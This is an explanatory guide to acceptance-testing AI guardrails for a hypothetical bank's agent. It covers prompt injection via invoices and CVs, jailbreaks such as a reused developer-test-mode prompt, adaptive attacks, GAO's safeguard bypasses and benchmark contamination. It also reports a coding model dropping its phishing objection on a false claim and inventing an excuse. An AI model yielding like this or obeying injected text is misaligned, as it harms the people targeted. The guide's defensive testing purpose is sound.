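# Acceptance testing AI guardrails beyond known attack strings

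## Guardrails, attacks and what an acceptance test is for

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now answer customers, read incoming email and look things up in company databases, work that brings them into contact with strangers. A guardrail is a component, separate from the model, that inspects what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks or flags some of it. Many organisations buy guardrails as finished products. Buyers often check whether a product works by sending it well-known attacks and counting how many it stops. An acceptance test is a stricter check that the buyer carries out against criteria agreed beforehand, in order to decide whether to start using the product.

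According to *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), the main attraction of guardrails is that they work without changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that rents its model usually cannot retrain it but can put a filter in front of it.

### Where a guardrail sits

A hypothetical bank has a customer-service agent, a language model that can use tools as well as write. The agent reads email, looks up payments, drafts replies and opens disputes. A customer writes that a shop has charged her twice and attaches the shop's invoice.

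An *input filter* checks the body of her email before the model receives it. If the filter blocks the email, the model doesn't run, and a member of staff can deal with the message.

If the email goes through, the agent opens the invoice and fetches the payment record. Both come back as text, which the agent's software adds to the model's existing input. A *detector for documents and tool results* checks this text as it arrives. The invoice clearly comes from outside the bank, but so does part of the payment record, because the shop wrote the purchase description.

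The model then drafts a reply and proposes to open a dispute. An *output filter* checks the draft, and in a careful design also the proposed action, before either takes effect. Some output filters act while the model is still writing. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that cut an answer off partway. The truncated answer reaches the buyer's software as a successful response carrying a refusal code, so a company that monitors only for errors will miss the refusal.

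Any of these checks can be built in different ways. Wang and colleagues sort guardrails into those that apply fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases, those that use a statistical model or classifier, and those that ask another language model. The bank could give the draft reply to a second, general-purpose model and ask whether it reveals anything about another customer. This kind of *judge* can apply a policy for which nobody has built a classifier, but it is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that such detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

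Guardrails also differ in whether they check single words, messages or whole conversations at once. A customer who spreads one forbidden request over five innocent-looking emails may well get past a filter that scores each email separately.

According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems rely on separate guard models, typically with one filter on the prompt and one on the response. A bank that bought this pair would have to ask whether the prompt filter also checks the invoice. The paper also objects to external filters in general, because an injected instruction has already affected the model's processing by the time a filter checks the response. How much that matters depends on what the agent can do before the check. The bank can still stop a draft waiting in a queue, but it cannot recall an email the agent sent halfway through the task.

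### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to get a model to do what its developer or operator forbids. Suppose the bank's agent must not recommend shares. To get tips anyway, a customer asks it to write a scene from a play in which a clerk tells an old friend which shares to buy.

In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. Suppose the shop has added a line in tiny white type at the bottom of its invoice, telling any AI system that reads it to praise the shop's loyalty card. The customer forwards the invoice without noticing the line, and the answer she gets includes an advertisement for the card.

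*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It adds that jailbreaks usually aim to produce content harmful to the public, whereas injections target particular people's private data, files and emails sent in their name. NIST gives two examples that should worry a bank. A planted instruction can make a model in an email program forward certain messages to the attacker, or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list.

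Prompt injection exploits the way language models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. The recruiter intends the CV to be treated as data, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

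The meaning of "prompt injection" varies. NIST's glossary includes some attacks by the user and calls attacks planted in content the model reads "indirect" prompt injections, so a buyer comparing suppliers' test reports has to check which meaning each report uses.

The distinction between jailbreaks and injections determines where a tester has to put the attack. A jailbreak belongs in the body of an email, while an injection has to arrive in an attachment, a forwarded message or a database record. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open security community, recommends sending test attacks by the same route that untrusted data takes into the system. It also recommends using the system's own interface, because attacks sent directly to the model bypass the filters meant to stop them.

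### From a score to a block

A guardrail classifier learns from examples labeled harmful or harmless. It gives each new text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles the harmful examples. The guardrail flags a text only when its score exceeds a *threshold*. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.50 flags an email that scores 0.62, but one with a threshold of 0.70 lets it through. Lowering the threshold flags more attacks but also more messages from honest customers. The score is not necessarily a probability, so 0.62 need not mean that 62 in every 100 such emails are attacks.

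Suppose, for illustration, that the bank sends its filter 200 attack emails, each with a different goal and each sent once, along with 5,000 harmless emails.

| Illustrative counts | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack emails | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless emails | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

A guardrail's *detection rate* is the share of attacks it flags, so flagging 180 out of 200 attacks gives a rate of 90%. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags, so flagging 50 out of 5,000 gives a rate of 1%.

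The *attack success rate* is the share of attacker goals achieved, and the table cannot supply it, because it depends on what the agent did with the 20 attacks that got through. Say it ignored 12 and carried out 8. The attack success rate is then 8 out of 200, or 4%. Wang and colleagues put the condition formally: an attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows the text *and* the model still produces the harmful result. In the bank's case:

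attack success rate = share let through × share of those that work = 10% × 40% = 4%

A weak filter in front of a cautious model can show a low attack success rate because the model may refuse attacks the filter misses, so a buyer who wants to judge the filter also needs its detection rate.

An attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts made at each goal. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries at each goal would achieve about 34% of them, since 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure could be lower if some goals resist every try, or higher if the attacker learns from failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that are not meaningfully comparable.

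*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev in front of a language model, with the threshold at 0.50, on two public collections of prompts. AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, and XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. With the filter in place, the number of AdvBench prompts the model answered fell from 349 of 520 to 2, and the number of harmful XSTest prompts it answered fell from 178 of 200 to 15.

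Jev itself blocked 517 prompts on one list and 181 on the other, detection rates of 99.4% and 90.5% at the same threshold. The model refused a few of the rest on its own. Jev also blocked 24 of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the model refused another three. In a further set-up with a less abrupt cutoff, Jev blocked the highest-scoring prompts immediately, let the model answer those in a middle range, and then checked the answers.

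### What an acceptance test decides

The term "acceptance testing" comes from software engineering. ISTQB, the international board that certifies software testers, defines it in its *Glossary of Software Testing Terms* as formal testing to establish whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria, so that the customer can decide whether to accept it. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2018) calls it contractual acceptance testing when the criteria are the terms of a contract.

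ISTQB's *Certified Tester Specialist Syllabus Foundation Level Acceptance Testing* (2019) requires each acceptance criterion to be a measurable statement that is either true or false. Under the syllabus, business staff and testers should begin writing the criteria together while they are still working out the requirements. For example, "The filter flags no more than 1 in 100 of last month's harmless emails" qualifies as a criterion (the figure is illustrative), but "The filter copes well with customer email" is too vague to measure.

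A supplier's benchmark score serves a different purpose, which is to help a buyer draw up a shortlist. The score comes from a fixed set of texts, usually at a threshold the supplier chose, and doesn't take into account the bank's own email or the tools its agent can use.

Research red-teaming is even less like an acceptance test. NIST defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, and a list of flaws has no pass mark. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers ample computing power because they are testing whether a defence can be effective at all, not how hard it is to break. The bank needs to know how hard its filter is to break, because it has to decide whether the filter holds up well enough against the attackers it expects without blocking more customers than the bank can accept.

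The methods still overlap, and OWASP AI Exchange shows how an attack exercise can produce a pass-or-fail result. Testers use the same model version, tools and permissions as the live system, and repeat each attack because a model may respond differently to the same text. The test fails if the harm is too severe to accept given how likely the attack is. Under that rule, an attack that gets an advertisement into a reply and one that mails out a bank statement do not count equally, even though each adds one to the number of successful attacks.

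### Three questions that need separate checks

Asking whether a guardrail works can mean asking at least three things: whether it is switched on, whether it catches published attacks, and whether it will stop attacks that nobody has sent it yet.

Since the early 1990s, antivirus software has had a standard test that answers only the first question. The European antivirus institute EICAR distributes the EICAR test file, a harmless 68-character program that prints a short message, and most antivirus products react to it as if it were a virus. The institute's download page, *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. The file's makers wanted it to be simple enough for a helpdesk operator to read out over the telephone.

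*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus industry's testing-standards body, AMTSO, explains that detecting the EICAR test file shows that a product is installed and "awake", but not that it is configured properly or can detect a single real virus. A product needs only to match a known string exactly to recognise the file, and it need not react if one word of the message changes. People have nonetheless used the file to compare products, which AMTSO regards as a misuse. One worm began with the EICAR string, and many products at first reported it as the harmless test file.

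Language models have had something similar. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a fixed string that triggered a refusal, so that they could check how their software handled one. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that the string stopped working as of May 2026. The bank can agree with the supplier on a harmless phrase that the filter always flags, then place it in an email body, an attachment and a payment record in turn. This test takes a few minutes. If the phrase in the attachment raises no flag, the filter is not checking attachments.

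A *replay test* sends the filter a fixed list of published attacks to check whether it blocks known attacks. Because these attacks are real, a pass is more informative than a pass on the EICAR file. But a filter that only blocked exact matches to a copy of the list would score 100%, and anyone could get past it by changing a word. Although no supplier sells quite that product, a filter trained on the published attacks may behave somewhat like it, and the buyer cannot tell how much from the replay score alone. David C advises wariness towards any defence that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

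The remaining attacks are those nobody has sent yet, which are the ones the bank is paying to stop. Some will be *new attacks*, which the supplier has never seen and whose writers had no feedback from the filter. Others will be *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker watches how the system reacts and revises the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues used this method to break defences with reported attack success rates near zero. Testing against either kind requires people or programs to write fresh attacks, and NIST cautions that even then an evaluation may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

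## Writing the requirement before testing

Before the bank tests its filter with new attacks, it needs to decide who the attacker is, what counts as harm and how much harm is too much. If it waits until the results are in, the people deciding will usually have a reason to want the filter to pass, such as an announced launch date.

Suppose the bank sends its agent 200 new attacks and 14 succeed, a rate of 7%. A project manager points out that four of the 14 relied on an internal policy no outsider would know, so the bank drops them from the test. Two more produced only a bad draft, which staff would probably have caught, so the bank counts them as failures. That leaves eight successes out of 196 attacks, or 4%. Both arguments may be sound, but nobody checked the 186 failed attacks as carefully for ones that failed by bad luck, so every correction lowered the success rate.

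*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) proposes starting with "acceptance contracts", which state what the system must do, what it must not do, how the team will measure both, and who is accountable for the remaining risk. The team then writes tests that the current system fails, improves the system, and releases it once it passes. Anyone who changes a pass threshold has to justify it, because the change can matter as much as a change to the model. If the team releases the system despite a failure, it records the waiver, who approved it, and the remaining risk.

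Liang wrote for teams that build their own systems, and the bank cannot rebuild the supplier's filter. The bank can still borrow the idea of starting with failing tests by running its attacks on a test copy of the agent with the filter switched off. If the agent ignores an attack without the filter, that attack provides no evidence that the filter prevents harm. The protocol is still a proposal, and Liang leaves for future work a comparison with teams that adjust prompts informally or run a benchmark at the end.

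### Choosing the attacker

A requirement has to state what the simulated attacker can see, learn, know and spend.

| Choice | Weak attacker | Intermediate attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sees only what the agent sends or does | Also sees the filter's score for each text | Has a full copy of the filter |
| Feedback | Learns nothing after an attempt | Learns whether a reply arrived | Sees the full result and revises the attack |
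| Knowledge of the defence | Does not know there is a filter | Knows which product the bank uses | Knows its design and settings |
| Attempt budget | One try | Dozens of tries | Thousands of tries, or weeks of work |

An attacker's method depends heavily on their access to the filter. Someone with a full copy can calculate which changes of wording would lower the filter's score most. Someone who sees only scores can change a sentence, notice that the score fell from 0.81 to 0.74, and keep the change. Someone with neither has to guess from the agent's behaviour why an attempt failed.

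The bank should allow for the possibility that outsiders have more access to the filter than its customers appear to have. Anyone can download a filter whose weights are public. If the supplier sells accounts to anyone, an attacker can buy one and practise against the filter, seeing its scores, before emailing the bank.

The feedback an attacker can get is also easy to underestimate, particularly for prompt injection. A shopkeeper who hides an instruction in an invoice doesn't normally see the bank's reply to the customer, but he can open an account at the same bank, forward his own invoice and read the reply.

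Testers can express the attempt budget as a number of tries, a length of time or a sum of money. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance was 1.4% on a benchmark of attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak a model reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

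Setting the requirement as a price lets the bank compare it with what a fraudster would gain. A number of attempts is easier to keep constant when comparing two suppliers, because it doesn't change with the cost of the attacker's tools.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Security researchers tend to assume a capable attacker who knows the design. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to always assume that attackers know the attacks in the test set. An attack is therefore likely if outsiders can write to the system directly. The likelihood of an attack through an instruction planted in a document depends on whether the attacker can alter the document unnoticed.

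The guide also recommends varying each attack with synonyms, encodings or different formatting. According to the guide, resisting these variations counts only a little in a filter's favor, because tools that generate them are widely available. That resistance mainly deters people who are casually trying to make the model misbehave. Where the harm would be severe, the guide says a system should withstand deliberate attempts.

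The opposing view is that the bank will rarely meet such an attacker. Elaborate tests cost money, and if the bank rejects a filter because a research team can bypass it, the bank may end up with a lower threshold that blocks more customers, or with no filter at all.

The most direct evidence for this view is *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's security research group, Talos. Talos collected prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Some users described the work as a hacking contest or a paid search for bugs, and others split a risky job across several sessions.

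A user building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses asked the model whether the plan was legal. The model said it was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The user replied that they were his former customers. His datasets contradicted this, but the model withdrew its objection and invented another excuse for him.

Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a blog post from a consultancy that builds guardrails, uses the Talos findings to argue for testing ordinary pretexts first, such as plain claims of authority and polite persistence. This is sensible advice, if only because these tests are cheap and can reveal a failing filter before the bank pays for more sophisticated ones.

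The Talos logs are weaker evidence for testing *only* dull pretexts. They come from people who left their logs behind, so careful attackers are probably under-represented. They also concern people misusing chat and coding models directly, whereas the bank also has to worry about injections. Attackers who succeed with a plain claim also have no reason to try anything harder.

When models refused, some of the attackers adapted. One stopped arguing and switched to an uncensored model, which complied. The operators of an attack toolkit called Hephaestus divided each campaign among more than a dozen narrowly focused agents and favoured neutral wording, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign of refusals. An attacker who wants the bank's customer records has more reason to keep trying, because only the bank's agent has access to them and switching to another model won't help. In Axios' *Hackers'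 AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos's Nick Biasini advises companies not to trust model guardrails and to log what AI agents do on their networks.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan an attack with explosives or on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques.

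*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details from the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. Under the stopping rule they had set, a test would end when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They began with prewritten prompts drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-ups based on each system's answers, and these worked. A buyer who had stopped after the prewritten prompts would have passed all four products.

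GAO's investigators were not criminals, so their tests show what a determined amateur could do, not how often anyone does it. The tests also clear up a confusion in the dispute by showing that an attacker can use simple techniques and still adapt. The evidence of simple misuse therefore supports giving testers less technical knowledge and less access to the filter's internals, but it gives the bank no reason to deny them feedback or repeated attempts.

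### Counting harm instead of flags

The bank is paying to prevent unauthorised actions and disclosures, so its main measure of success should be whether any occurred. Counting flags is a poor substitute, because a filter may flag an email after the agent has acted on it, or send an alert that nobody reads for days. It may also miss an attack that causes no harm because the agent ignores it.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with its own check for harm. If the attacker wants a statement sent to an outside address, the tester searches the outgoing mail. If the attacker wants to open a false dispute, the tester looks in the disputes database. For such harms, according to the guide, checking the affected system is more effective than scanning the model's output. Other harms, such as misleading advice, have no obvious pattern to search for and need a human reader or another model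 to assess them. If an attack succeeds but raises an alert, testers may consider how quickly staff would respond.

Under the guide, a search tool that returns documents the user has no right to see fails the test even if the model doesn't use them, because the data has already crossed the boundary that should have contained it. In the bank's case, if the payment lookup fetches another customer's record, the tester should record a failure whatever the final email contains.

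GAO's tests show how much the unit of counting matters. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy expectations. Yet GAO obtained usable information from all four platforms. A conversation can contain a hundred acceptable answers and still give the attacker what he wanted, so the bank should count the goals attackers achieve rather than individual messages.

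Since a cautious agent can hide a weak filter, the bank should keep the filter's detection rate as a supporting figure.

### How severity changes the pass mark

Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is several times more serious than the one before. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
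- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find the technique

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored higher. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

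*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The November 2026 proposal resembles CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely match the first three of Anthropic's scores. Anthropic also scores how easily an attacker can find the technique, and gives the highest score to techniques that are already public.

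The bank can't adopt Anthropic's scale unchanged. An injection that sends one customer's statement to a stranger would score at or near zero because it teaches nobody how to hack, but the bank would consider it among the worst possible results. The bank would still benefit from copying Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated score if they think the formula understates the risk, but may never lower it. Applying this rule to the bank's own severity ratings would remove one easy way to turn a fail into a pass.

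Severity matters because the same success rate can be tolerable for one harm and ruinous for another. Suppose the bank expects 1,000 attacks a year at each of two goals: slipping an advertisement into a reply, which costs $5 to fix, and sending a statement to a stranger, which costs $20,000. If 5% of the attacks succeed, the advertisements cost $250 a year and the leaked statements cost $1 million. To keep the cost of leaks to $10,000 a year, the bank would need a success rate of 0.05%, which no test with a few hundred attacks can confirm.

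For harms that serious, the bank would do better to make the action impossible. Its mail system could refuse to send a statement anywhere except the address on file, whatever the agent requests. Convective recommends more generally that software check permission somewhere the conversation cannot affect. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing such controls by sending them improper requests directly, without involving the model.

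The test can still include the most harmful goals, but with a stricter rule. Liang suggests allowing no critical safety failures in the tests before release, and adds that seeing none does not prove the probability of one is zero.

### What to ask the supplier

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), US federal officials said their main difficulties in buying AI included defining requirements and contract terms, and arranging early testing and continuous evaluation. The report urges agencies to collect and apply lessons from their purchases. Officials also said that they acquire AI as a service, with the vendor providing capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. A buyer with this arrangement may test one version and later end up using another.

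The bank should request the following before it designs its test, because the answers affect which attacks are worth writing.

| Evidence to request | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| Sources of the training data, including any public attack collections | A high score on a collection means little if the filter trained on it |
| The dataset, threshold and false-alarm rate behind each advertised score | A supplier can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold |
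| The version that earned each score and the version on sale | They may be different products in practice |
| Languages tested, with a separate score for each | An average can hide a language in which the filter barely works |
| Past adaptive tests, with the testers' access, the attempts per goal and the results | "Red-teamed" could mean an afternoon with published prompts |

Some suppliers will refuse, for commercial reasons, to describe their training data. The bank can then name the public collections it cares about and ask whether the supplier trained on each one. If the supplier doesn't answer, the bank should assume it did. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes scores from private tests like these more useful than scores on public lists.

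A supplier that has never commissioned an adaptive test may still have a good filter, but the bank has less evidence of that and should plan a larger test of its own. It should also ask which weaknesses the supplier already knows about. A supplier that reports none probably hasn't looked for them. Liang includes known blind spots in the release report for high-risk systems, alongside the dataset version, the system version and the statistical method.

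### Permission to attack the product

Hundreds of test attacks look much like a real attack to the company receiving them, and may breach its terms of service. The contract therefore has to explicitly permit the bank to attack the filter, and should specify the accounts, dates, methods and volume of traffic. If the bank rents its language model from another company, it needs that company's permission too, because some attacks will get through the filter and reach the model.

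GAO had no such agreement when it ran its covert tests. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account after the tests had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. The bank should have the supplier agree to preserve all logs and explain any suspension. If suspending accounts is part of the protection being sold, the testers should record any suspension as a test result.

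Because injections arrive in documents, the permission should also cover a dedicated test interface, which OWASP AI Exchange says testers may need. The bank could use it to submit invoices and payment records for invented customers.

The contract should also restrict what the supplier does with the test traffic. If the filter runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can read every attack the bank sends. It could train the filter on those attacks, or write a rule against each one, before the bank has finished testing. The contract should forbid both until the bank has made its decision.

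The two sides also need to agree how the bank will report what it finds. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that developers often offer no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, so researchers have had to rely on personal contacts. Some channels exist, including Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on the reporting platform HackerOne. A paying customer can also ask for a named contact, a deadline for a reply, and an agreement on when either side may publish the details.

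### The bank's requirement

The bank's finished requirement might look like this. All the figures are illustrative.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Traffic | The filter handles 200,000 messages a day in the configuration the bank will use |
| False alarms | The filter flags at most 0.1% of harmless messages |
| New attacks | At most 5% succeed at the first attempt |
| Adaptive attacks | Attackers reach at most 10% of their goals within 50 attempts at each |
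| Confidence | The bank has 95% confidence in each of these three bounds |
| Attacker | A customer or shopkeeper who knows which filter the bank uses, has read its public documentation and sees the agent's replies, but not the filter's scores or internals |
| Success | The agent takes an action or discloses information without authorisation, as the bank's own records confirm |
| Critical goals | Any success blocks acceptance until the bank has closed that route by other means |

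To meet the confidence requirement, the rates the bank observes will have to be lower than the limits in the table. Each message counts as one attempt, so a request spread over five emails counts as five. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing such exchanges separately. It also recommends setting minimum coverage in advance and reporting any untested threat categories.

The 10% limit for adaptive attacks is usually much stricter than the 5% limit for new ones, because an adaptive attacker can try each goal many times. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts per goal would reach about 92% of the goals. Keeping that figure to 10% would require a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. A filter could meet both limits more easily if attackers could reach a few goals on the first attempt and the rest not at all. The bank needs both limits because a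 filter can block most single attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

The business owner, the security team and the supplier should agree on the requirement before anyone runs an attack. This agreement would have settled both of the project manager's objections in advance. The testers would have removed the four attacks that relied on an internal policy, because the attacker defined in the requirement has read only public documentation. The two bad drafts would have counted as failed attacks only if the bank's records showed that a member of staff had stopped them.

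## Replaying known attacks and reading benchmark scores

The bank's requirement sets limits for new and adaptive attacks but not for well-known ones. The bank should still replay some well-known attacks first, because the test takes little effort and, if the guardrail fails badly, the bank can end the evaluation in an afternoon.

### What a replay test can find

A replay test can confirm that the filter is connected and scoring text. The harmless phrase agreed with the supplier partly confirms this, but the supplier may handle that phrase with a special rule rather than the classifier. If the filter flags a few published attacks placed in an email body, an attachment and a payment record, it is more likely that the classifier itself is working in all three places.

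Catching a handful of known strings shows little more than that a guardrail is responding. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a check of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. The classifier flagged all three of the explicit jailbreak-style strings that the testers used to confirm it was responding, but none of 19 bundles of files from attacks on an AI agent. It rated every bundle harmless with a score of at least 0.991. This may be partly because the testers joined each attack's files together and cut the text off at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so the classifier would never have received an instruction further down.

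Replay is a good way to look for large gaps of this kind. The bank can take an attack that the filter catches in a short email and move it to the bottom of a six-page invoice, put it in a table, and translate it into each language its customers write in. *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, from the software company deepset, describes two such gaps that the company found while building a detector. Translating an attack could get it past security measures, and joining an attack to a harmless request fooled the company's first models, especially if they had seen the harmless part in training.

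The saved results also give the bank a baseline, so replaying the known attacks is a useful routine check after updates. If a filter that caught 196 of 200 attacks in March catches only 150 in June, an update has probably broken something.

Some products fail badly on attacks that their developers had the chance to fix. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that simulates a developer test mode with no restrictions, which someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro unmodified, succeeding 100% of the time, and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two further attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

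DeepSeek had trained these safeguards into the model itself, so the result doesn't show how a separate guardrail would perform. But if the bank's filter failed in the same way, the bank would have no reason to pay for new attacks until the supplier had fixed that failure.

Test results also depend on which attacks are used. The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, using two standard sets of attacks from a published benchmark. A model can evidently do well on one public list and fail completely against a public attack that isn't on it. The bank should therefore add recent attacks from forums and social media to the standard list it uses, including attacks on earlier versions of the same product.

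### How much a pass is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the filters on the market are robust, meaning that they would meet the bank's limits for new and adaptive attacks. The other 70% are brittle. Every supplier knows the famous attacks, so 95% of the robust filters pass a replay test, and so do 85% of the brittle ones. Out of 1,000 filters, the results would be:

| Illustrative counts | Pass | Fail | Total |
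|---|---|---|---|
| Robust filters | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Brittle filters | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| All filters | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a filter is robust once it has passed:

chance of robust, given a pass = (0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 ÷ 0.880 ≈ 32%

Before the test, the bank had a 30% chance of having picked a robust filter. A pass raises that chance to about 32%, while a failure lowers it to 15 out of 120, or 12.5%, so the bank learns far more from a failure.

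The result depends mainly on how often brittle filters pass. If only half of them passed, a pass would raise the chance that a filter is robust to about 45%. If only 20% passed, it would raise that chance to 67%, which is the reason for using a harder test.

Replaying more lists doesn't help much. If the bank ran five replay tests with the same pass rates and independent results, passing all five would raise the chance only to about 43%. The real figure would be lower, because a supplier that trained its filter on one public list has probably trained it on the others.

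The 85% is a guess, because nobody has measured what share of brittle filters pass. The share is probably high because benchmarks saturate and published attacks end up in training data.

### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when most products score so high that it no longer separates good ones from bad ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives the example of MATH-500, a mathematics test on which the top models scored between 98.2 and 99.2. That range is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the models' order on the leaderboard means very little.

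*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. Newer benchmarks did only somewhat better, with 42.9% of those less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The analysis covered language model benchmarks in general, so it doesn't show how many guardrail benchmarks are saturated, but guardrail scores near 100% are also hard to tell apart. If one filter catches 198 of 200 published attacks and another catches 196, the difference between 99% and 98% is two attacks.

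*EvalSafetyGap* adds that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. The bank can reasonably drop a product that scores 60% where its rivals score 98%, but it shouldn't use those scores to choose between the rivals.

High scores may also be deserved, if every filter on the shortlist has become good at stopping attacks. To believe that, the bank would need to know that the filters hadn't learned from the test.

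### How public attacks become training data

Developers have plenty of published attacks to train on. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong et al., 2025) presents a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, along with more than a million harmless prompts. Suppliers have good reason to train on material like this, and their customers benefit when they do, but the same prompts then make a poor test. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the data a guardrail learned from is called *contamination*.

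A supplier can contaminate its product without meaning to, because many filters are built on a language model someone else trained on large amounts of web text. *Gate AI* (2026), a supplier's evaluation of its own product, says that well-known public collections of prompt injections "almost certainly" appear in the training data of any detector built on a modern foundation model, including its own.

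Some developers check whether their benchmarks overlap with their training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared its benchmarks with all 736,803 texts in the training corpus after training the guardrail. In one set of attacks, 10% of the items overlapped with the corpus because both contained the same public jailbreak templates, word for word. Another benchmark had a 3.2% overlap. The paper also warned that the reserved test portion of WildGuardMix, a public collection, was not an independent check because the guardrail was trained on the rest of the collection.

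That warning covers a kind of overlap that a search for copies can't find. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how this overlap affected fifteen released prompt-injection detectors. One benchmark, BIPIA, plants attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. Another, AgentDojo, simulates an agent working in applications such as a bank and an office. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts, then counted the attacks it caught.

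The detector PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of the attacks, but caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks behind the 95.1% figure were among them, because BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu used only the test half. Removing exact copies made little difference, since both halves came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of email and table. With the training half included, PIGuard scored 97.9%.

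Liu also tested PIGuard on attacks in a setting its training data didn't cover. That data included 53 of the 62 attacks in a collection called InjecAgent, as short prompts. Liu planted all 62 in product names in a simulated shop's records, where a dishonest seller might put them. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with the other nine. In Liu's tests, detectors did well on inputs that looked like their training inputs, whether or not the particular attack was in the training data, so memorising strings doesn't fully explain their failures.

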